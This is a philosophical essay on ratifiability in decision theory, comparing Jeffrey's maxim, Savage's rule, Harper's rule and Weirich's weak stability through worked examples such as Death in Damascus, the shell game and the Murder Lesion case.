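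The answer works only if X supposes his decision causally. He has to hold fixed that Y is probably going left and ask what would happen if he himself went right. Y would still be going left, so X would be wrong to expect to miss him. This will convince a causal decision theorist, but it gives no new argument to someone who thinks X should suppose his decision as he would any other piece of news. Jeffrey's acceptance of two-boxing doesn't commit him to the causal reading either, since the maxim also recommends two boxes.

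A defender of Jeffrey could add that the later belief rests on more evidence, and that people should normally defer to their better-informed selves. But X would be better informed whatever he decided, and his three possible later selves disagree about Y. If he averages their opinions, weighted by how likely he is to become each of them, he gets back his original probability of 0.695 that Y goes left. So a general policy of deferring to his later opinions supports his probabilities before the choice at least as well as it supports the maxim.

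The objection is harder to answer here than in Newcomb's problem. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can say that she would have had $1,000 less if she had taken only that box. But if X goes right, he will probably discover that Y went right too, and that going left would have given him 1.1. He can then say that he did what seemed best before he decided, but not that he did what was best in the actual circumstances.

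X may also be unable to go through with a decision to go right, because once he updates on that decision, going left will look much better to him. Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, argues that in some cases an agent can bring herself to perform the best act only if she updates by "imaging" rather than by ordinary conditioning. Conditioning discards the possibilities in which she did not make the decision and rescales the rest. Imaging moves the probability of each discarded possibility to the most similar one in which she did make it. If the most similar possibility is always one in which Y does the same as before, X's probability for Y's going left stays at 0.695, and he can carry on to the right without regret. But he then ignores evidence he considers 85% reliable, and he could expect to lose money if he bet on Y's direction using these probabilities.

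In *Stable and Retrievable Options*, Rabinowicz goes further in Savage's direction and calls heeding stability a form of "wishful acting".

### When X knows which rule he follows

At the fork, X thinks he will probably go left, which neither rule recommends. He could not think this if he had the self-knowledge assumed in Skyrms's ratifiability lemma. The lemma concerns an agent who is about to receive information, perhaps from an experiment or from further thought. If she knows that she will update on it and then maximise Savage value, and knows which act she would choose after each possible result, even when acts tie, she must already be certain that she will choose a stable act.

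To prove this, take any act A that she has some chance of choosing, and group together all the results that would lead her to choose it. After each of these results, A has at least as high a Savage value as any other act. Suppose she learned only that one of these results had occurred. Her probabilities for the states would be an average of those she would have after the individual results, so A would still be at least as good as any other act. But for her, learning that one of these results has occurred amounts to learning that she will do A. So A is at least as good as any other act on the supposition that she will do it, which makes it stable. An unstable act must therefore have probability zero.

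The economist Robert Aumann used the same reasoning in 1987, though without isolating the concept of ratifiability. He wanted to show that if the players of a game have common knowledge that they are all rational, they must be in what he called a correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, a player who was privately told which act she was going to choose would have no reason to choose another.

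At the fork, going straight is the only stable act, so if X has the self-knowledge the lemma requires, he must be certain he will go straight. The probability that Y goes straight then rises to 0.85, and the Savage values become 0.175 for left, 0.35 for straight and 0.075 for right. Savage's rule now agrees with the maxim. The two objections also disappear, because if both travellers have this self-knowledge, they will go straight and meet, and neither will regret his decision.

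The assumption about ties matters because the rules agree only if X knows which act he will choose as well as which rule he will follow. Suppose X knows that he will maximise Savage value, but not what he would do if two acts tied. He could then consistently give himself about a 56% chance of going left, a 44% chance of going right and no chance of going straight. Y would have about a 51% chance of going left and a 41% chance of going right, so left and right would both have a Savage value of about 0.51 for X. Savage's rule would allow either act, but the maxim would reject both and could not be applied to going straight, because X would give that decision probability zero.

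Rationality cannot require this much self-knowledge in every decision. In Skyrms's example of the Mean Demon, a demon has predicted which of two acts the agent will choose and has arranged to punish her for it, with a penalty of 50 for one act and 100 for the other. She is certain that his prediction is right. Whichever act she supposes she will choose, the other looks better, so neither is stable. By the lemma, if she knew that she would maximise Savage value, she would be certain of choosing a stable act. There is none, so nobody in her position could have that knowledge. Skyrms remarks that such self-knowledge "flirts with paradox". She may still maximise Savage value without knowing that she will.

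X could have the knowledge, but he does not need it to apply Savage's rule. In *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), Rabinowicz points out that an agent can work out which act is rational without assuming that he will perform it. X's history also gives him good reason to think he will go left, so expecting to do so is not obviously irrational.

But even modest self-knowledge undermines Savage's advice at the fork. With the illustrative figures, right has the higher Savage value only while X thinks he is at least 13 percentage points more likely to decide on left than on right, so the advice is to go right only when X thinks he will probably not follow it. If he works out that he should go right and begins to think that he will, the advice changes to left.

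### Whether X can predict his own choice

Some philosophers reject the example at an earlier point, because they think that a person who is deliberating should not have probabilities for his own options at all. X cannot avoid having them if he has the opinions about Y that the story gives him. Rabinowicz shows how to recover them from the probabilities of events that depend evidentially on the agent's choice. Here the calculation is

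P(X decides left) = (0.695 − 0.075) / (0.85 − 0.075) = 0.8

where 0.075 is the probability that Y goes left if X does not decide to.

Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi are the main defenders of the view that deliberation crowds out prediction. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem, because it requires probabilities for the agent's own choices. The travellers' case requires them too, so by the same reasoning it is not a proper decision problem either, and Jeffrey and Savage have nothing to disagree about.

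In Levi's argument, an agent prefers act A to act B, and someone offers him a bet that pays a fixed prize if he does A. He can do A and take the bet, which is worthwhile at any price up to the full prize. If his probability for A is the rate at which he would bet on it, he must therefore be certain that he will do A. Levi also holds that an act is not an option for someone who is certain he will not perform it. B was therefore never an option, and there is nothing for a principle of rational choice to rule out.

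Rabinowicz objects that being willing to do A and take the bet is different from being willing to take the bet on its own. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be happy to change lanes and accelerate, but he will not want to accelerate if he doubts that he will change lanes. Levi answers that the combination is itself an option under the agent's control, so there is no room for such doubts. In his view, someone who considers the bet on its own is no longer deliberating about A.

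Levi says that his argument depends on equating probabilities with betting rates, and this is where it is weakest. An offer to bet on my own act gives me a new motive for performing it, so my response does not measure how likely I thought the act before the offer. Rabinowicz concludes that the link between belief and betting is looser than Levi assumes. He adds that X could have predicted his choice before he reached the fork, and it is hard to see why he should have to give up the prediction on arrival when his evidence has not changed. (Rabinowicz makes this point about agents in general.)

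In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek also rejects the main arguments for Levi's view, including the betting argument. *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* treats much of the dispute as one about terminology. If credences are defined by behaviour, as in Frank Ramsey's model, a deliberator cannot have credences about her own acts, but a trivial extension of the model allows her to.

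X can believe that he will probably go left and still have to decide which road to take. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) illustrates the difference between predicting and deciding with a volunteer who has let neuroscientists implant a chip that controls her thoughts. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. Her prediction that she will go rests on evidence, whereas a decision to go would rest on her reasons for walking.

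## Death in Damascus and the shell game: when no option, or only a poor one, is ratifiable

The maxim can yield advice at the fork because one of the three roads is ratifiable. In Death in Damascus, a problem Gibbard and Harper had already described in 1978, no option is ratifiable. You can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo. Death has predicted, very reliably, which city you will be in, and will look for you there. You die if you are in that city and get a reprieve if you are in the other.

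Harper sets the value of meeting Death at −100 and of a reprieve at 0. Your decision is evidence of where Death is but has no influence on it, so the values are, to a close approximation:

| | Value of staying | Value of going to Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Supposing a decision to stay | −100 | 0 |
| Supposing a decision to go | 0 | −100 |

Deciding on either city makes the other look better, and a small reason to prefer one of them does not change this. If staying would let you visit your mother, which is worth 5 to you, every value for staying rises by 5, but neither decision becomes ratifiable. Under Jeffrey's 1965 rule, you should stay, because −95 is better than −100.

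Jeffrey guessed that only an irrational agent could be left without a ratifiable option, and that her beliefs or preferences must be pathological in some way. Rabinowicz found it a mystery why Jeffrey thought so, and described a non-pathological case of his own in the longer English paper. Wanting to live and trusting a predictor with a good record are not obviously irrational. Skyrms's lemma partly supports Jeffrey, since it shows that an agent with enough self-knowledge always has a ratifiable option, but an agent can lack that knowledge without being irrational.

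Rabinowicz also pointed out that Savage's rule still yields a recommendation when nothing is ratifiable. If you think there is a 60% chance that Death is in Damascus, staying is worth −60 and leaving −40, so you should leave. But this recommendation has the same weakness as the one Savage's rule yields at the fork. Once you expect to follow it, you will think Death is probably in Aleppo, and the same rule will recommend staying.

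### Ten cents under a shell

In Skyrms's shell game, you choose one of three shells and keep the money under it. A very good predictor has placed the money according to which shell he expected you to choose:

| | Predicted shell 1 | Predicted shell 2 | Predicted shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose shell 1 | $0.10 | $0 | $0 |
| Choose shell 2 | $0 | $10 | $200 |
| Choose shell 3 | $0 | $100 | $20 |

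If you suppose you will choose shell 2, you expect $10 under it and $100 under shell 3. If you suppose you will choose shell 3, you expect $20 under it and $200 under shell 2. Only shell 1 is ratifiable, because if you suppose you will choose it, you expect the other two to be empty.

Suppose you are certain the predictor is right and think you are equally likely to choose each shell. The Savage values of shells 1, 2 and 3 are then about 3 cents, $70 and $40, so Savage's rule recommends shell 2. The Jeffrey values are 10 cents, $10 and $20, so the 1965 rule recommends shell 3. The maxim recommends shell 1.

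This result is worse for the maxim than the one at the fork, where going straight at least had the highest Jeffrey value. If you find $20 under shell 3, you will wish you had chosen shell 2, but avoiding that regret by choosing shell 1 costs you $19.90.

Some machine learning programs also move away from unratifiable choices. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Bell and colleagues about programs that learn a value for each action from the rewards they receive. If the rewards depend directly on the program's policy, the program cannot converge to an unratifiable policy and may not converge to the best one. In the shell game, a program that had nearly settled on shell 3 would occasionally try shell 2, find $200 and start to favor that shell.

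### Harper's rule and mixed strategies

Harper's rule, to take the ratifiable option with the highest Savage value, gives no recommendation when no option is ratifiable. Harper accepts this and regards such cases as "genuinely pathological". He admits that the restriction to ratifiable options is radical. In the shell game, shell 1 is sure to have the highest Savage value only if you are more than 99.86% certain that the predictor expected you to choose it. But he thinks an unratifiable choice undermines itself, because committing to it is evidence that the commitment is irrational.

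Harper defends the rule by adding mixed strategies to the options, as game theorists do. A mixed strategy leaves the choice to a chance device with fixed probabilities. Harper assumes that Death can predict which mixture you will use but not how the device will come out. If you toss a fair coin, you have an even chance of escaping wherever Death goes, so your expected value is −50. If you instead give staying a 60% chance, you should expect Death in Damascus, and your expected value falls to −60. If you suppose that you will toss the coin, neither city is better than the other, so tossing it is ratifiable.

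In the shell game, Harper assumes that your probabilities for the predictions, given a mixture, match the mixture itself. Let q be the chance of choosing shell 2, with shell 3 getting the rest. The values are

U(shell 2) = 10q + 200(1 − q) = 200 − 190q

U(shell 3) = 100q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 80q

These are equal when q is two thirds, and both are then about $73.33. The mixture of two thirds and one third is therefore ratifiable. Shell 1 is ratifiable too, but Harper's rule prefers the mixture unless you begin almost certain that the predictor expected shell 1. (An even mixture would be worth $82.50 under the same assumption. It isn't ratifiable, because shell 2 alone would then be worth $105.)

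Harper also uses mixtures against an example by Reed Richter, in which you expect your partner to choose whatever you choose. You get 10 if you both choose the first act, 100 if you choose differently, and −1,000 if you both choose the second. Richter thinks you should obviously choose the first act, although it is unratifiable. Harper replies that you can do better by choosing it with a probability of about 92%. If your partner uses the same mixture, your expected payoff is 16.8. This mixture is also ratifiable.

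Which mixture is ratifiable depends on what you think the predictor does when he foresees that you will use one. In the version of Death in Damascus with the visit to your mother, Harper recommends a fair coin, which has an expected value of −47.5 wherever Death goes. But if Death is as likely to be in each city as you are, as in the shell game, a fair coin makes staying worth −45 and leaving −50, so the coin is not ratifiable. The ratifiable mixture, also worth −47.5, gives staying a probability of 52.5%. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) discusses a version where fleeing has a penalty and some causal theories prescribe fleeing with a probability of 0.474.

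### What if the travellers may not toss a coin?

In a note, Harper calls Rabinowicz's 1985 paper an "excellent and quite fair discussion supporting unconditional utility" and says that an example similar to the shell game is at its heart. He does not apply mixed strategies to that example, but it is easy to do. Suppose that X goes left with probability q and otherwise right, and that Y uses the same mixture with a separate device. Then

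U(left) = 0.1 + (1 − q) = 1.1 − q

U(right) = q

These are equal when q is 0.55. Going straight would then be worth −0.5, so the mixture is ratifiable. The mixture is worth 0.55, compared with 0.5 for going straight with a twin who is certain to do the same. With the mixture, the travellers would meet slightly less than half the time, but they would save the toll.

The disagreement with Savage remains. If Y has a 69.5% chance of going left, as in the earlier illustrative probabilities, the mixture has a Savage value of about 0.45, while going right has 0.695. A mixture's Savage value is an average of the values of its component acts, so it can never exceed the highest of them. Harper's rule would replace the straight road with a better ratifiable option, but X would still have to reject the option that looks best before he chooses.

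Rabinowicz's ban on tossing coins rules out this escape anyway, which is a problem for Harper. He can call Death in Damascus pathological without a chance device, because no option is then ratifiable. But at the fork and in the shell game, one option is ratifiable even without a device, so his rule still applies. It recommends paying the toll in the first case and taking the ten cents in the second.

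In the blog post *Back to ratificationism?* (2014), Wolfgang Schwarz raises the possibility that no ban could stop an agent from mixing her options. He suggests that an agent's real options are states of mind, which include indecision as well as decisions. If you remain suitably undecided between the two cities, your state of mind works like a mixed strategy, and it is ratifiable. Harper similarly suggested that if an agent kept changing her mind until she was equally inclined to stay and to go, and then had to choose on a whim, she would herself serve as the chance device.

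Schwarz was not entirely convinced, because someone might punish indecision just as someone might punish coin-tossing. He later noted in *Decision problems without equilibria* that in some problems no act is ratifiable and no state of indecision is stable.

In *A Note on the Existence of Ratifiable Acts*, Halpern (2018) proves that a ratifiable option must exist if randomising does not itself make the agent worse off and a mixture of acts gives no evidence of its own. The second assumption means that the probabilities of the states given the mixture are a weighted average of their probabilities given each act in it. Halpern maps each option to the options that would be best on the supposition that the agent takes it. An option is ratifiable if it is among the options it maps to, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one is. John Nash used the same method to prove that every finite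 game has an equilibrium.

The assumption about evidence matters even when randomising is free. In one of Halpern's examples, a predictor has put $1,000 in a red box or a blue one. If he expected you to choose one of the boxes outright, he put the money in the other. If he expected you to randomise, he put it in the red box. Choosing either box outright is unratifiable. So is every mixture, because if you suppose that you will randomise, you expect to do better by taking the red box outright.

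Halpern also rejects Harper's view that cases without a ratifiable option are pathological. Randomising takes mental effort, so it is not strange for it to have a disadvantage, and even a small one can leave an agent without a ratifiable option.

### From some weight to none

Rabinowicz's 1985 view that stability has some weight but isn't decisive fits the shell game better than Harper's rule does when there is no chance device. An agent can treat the fact that she would not regret choosing shell 1 as a reason to choose it, and still decide that $20 matters more. But if stability has some weight, she should be willing to give up some money for it, and the view needs an account of how much.

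Rabinowicz concluded in his 1988 paper that stability gives the agent no reasons for or against her options. This matches the answer he had already given on Savage's behalf about the fork. If X is justified in ignoring the opinion he would have after deciding to go right, because he now thinks it would be false, it is hard to see why that opinion should count even a little.

By then Paul Weirich had proposed a weaker requirement. In *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* (1986), he considers agents who cannot randomise, because their world is deterministic or because randomising carries a heavy penalty. He thinks these agents still have a rational choice, which in the shell game is shell 3. He also objects that Harper's rule uses out-of-date probabilities to choose among ratifiable options. In the Nice Demon example, Harper's rule requires an agent who thinks she will probably choose Act 1 to choose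 it and get 1, although she could have had 2.

Under Weirich's rule, an unratifiable act may still be acceptable if trying to improve on it would lead the agent in a circle. If she supposes that she will choose shell 3, shell 2 looks better, but if she then supposes that she will choose shell 2, shell 3 looks better. So she has no lasting reason to reject shell 3 in favor of shell 2. An act is opposed if some rival looks better on the supposition that she will do the act, and no chain of steps leads from the rival back to it, where each step goes to an act that looks at least as good on the supposition that she will do the previous one. His rule is to choose an unopposed act and, in problems like these, to take the one with the highest Jeffrey value. Weirich proves that every finite problem has an unopposed act. His rule recommends shell 3, Act 2 in the Nice Demon example and, in the version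 with the visit to your mother, staying in Damascus.

Rabinowicz calls this requirement weak stability, and argued in 1989 that it conflicts with dominance. An example that is not his, Newcomb's problem with a third option, shows how they can conflict. The predictor also prepares an envelope, which contains $2,000 if he expected the agent to take both boxes and is otherwise empty. If he expected her to take the envelope, he put $1 in the opaque box.

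| | Predicted one box | Predicted both | Predicted envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,001 |
| Take the envelope | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one in every column. In the original problem, this makes one-boxing opposed, because once the agent supposes that she will take both boxes, she has no reason to switch back to one. Here, the envelope looks better if she supposes that she will take both boxes, and one box looks better if she supposes that she will take the envelope, so one-boxing is unopposed. It also has the highest Jeffrey value, so Weirich's rule recommends it.

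Rabinowicz proved that a somewhat stronger requirement, "moderate" stability, avoids the conflict with dominance. But every form of stability conflicts with a condition he calls indifference, under which two acts are equally choiceworthy if they lead to the same outcome in every state. Suppose a gambler can bet on heads by raising either hand. Raising her right hand is a sign that the coin has landed heads, and raising her left is a sign of tails. Both bets always pay the same, but supposing she will raise her left hand, she would rather bet on tails, so only the right-handed bet is stable. Rabinowicz showed that a related condition, retrievability, satisfies both dominance and indifference.

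### Knowing that you will regret it

Cases without a ratifiable option returned to the debate in 2007, when Andy Egan used them against causal decision theory. In his Murder Lesion case, you are deciding whether to shoot a despot. Killing him would be worth 10, missing him would be worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that steadies the nerve but makes the hand shake. People with the lesion shoot 80% of the time and always miss, while people without it shoot 10% of the time and always hit. The figures come from Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, and they give the following values:

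| | Probability of the lesion | Value of shooting | Value of not shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Supposing a decision to shoot | 67% | −16.7 | 0 |
| Supposing a decision not to shoot | 5% | 7.9 | 0 |

Egan thinks that causal decision theory tells you to shoot, and that this is plainly wrong. Requiring decisions to be ratifiable does not give the answer he wants, because not shooting is also unratifiable. He therefore thinks the case counts against both causal decision theory and the ratifiability requirement.

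Joyce replies that causal decision theory does not tell you to act on your initial probabilities while ignoring free information about what your acts would cause. A blackjack player should not ask for another card before looking at the ones she has. In the same way, once you notice that shooting looks best, you should become more confident that you will shoot, and therefore that you have the lesion. This continues until the probability of the lesion is 25%, when shooting and not shooting are equally good. You may then do either, even though you know you will regret it.

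Joyce thus agrees with the later Rabinowicz that a rational choice need not be ratifiable. But Joyce's reply would also change Savage's advice at the fork. When X notices that going right looks best, he should become more confident that he will go right, and therefore that Y will too. His deliberation would end with left and right equally good, at about 0.51 each. He could then permissibly go left or right, but not straight, which is the only road the maxim allows.

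### A reason to look first

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz (2023), in *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism*, defends ratifiability on different grounds. He considers the bare principle that an agent may never choose an unratifiable act, and concedes that it sometimes forbids every option. But he argues that it never forbids her to gather free evidence before choosing, whereas causal decision theory sometimes does.

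His example is a psychology experiment run by a Professor Finkelstein. A black box and a white box each contain a quarter, and the agent may bet that the black box's quarter is heads up. Winning is worth 1, losing is −2, and not betting is 0. She may first look in the white box at no cost. Finkelstein predicts with 60% reliability whether people will look, and he has left the black box's quarter heads up if he expected her to. Looking therefore raises the probability of heads in the black box to 60%. If she finds heads in the white box, that probability rises to 80%, and she will bet, with an expected gain of 0.4. If she finds tails, it falls to 40%, and she will not bet. She is equally likely to find either, so supposing she looks, looking is worth 0.2. Not looking is worth 0, because she would not bet. Looking is therefore ratifiable, and Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that this holds generally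 under his assumptions.

Causal decision theory can give different advice. Suppose that the probability of heads is 40% if she does not look, and that she thinks there is only a 5% chance that she will. She then gives heads a probability of 41% overall. From the figures above, she would find heads in the white box two thirds of the time if the black box has heads, and a quarter of the time if it has tails. So the Savage value of looking is

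0.41 × ⅔ × 1 − 0.59 × ¼ × 2 ≈ −0.02

She should therefore not look. She foresees that if she looked, she would treat her looking as a sign of heads and then make a bet she now considers unwise.

On these figures, not looking is also ratifiable, so the bare principle allows her to do either. (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz gives figures that make not looking unratifiable. But in his figures looking raises the probability of heads from 50% to 60% while not looking leaves it at 50%, which is impossible for an agent who is equally likely to do either.) Under Harper's rule, she would choose between the two ratifiable acts by their Savage values, and so would not look.
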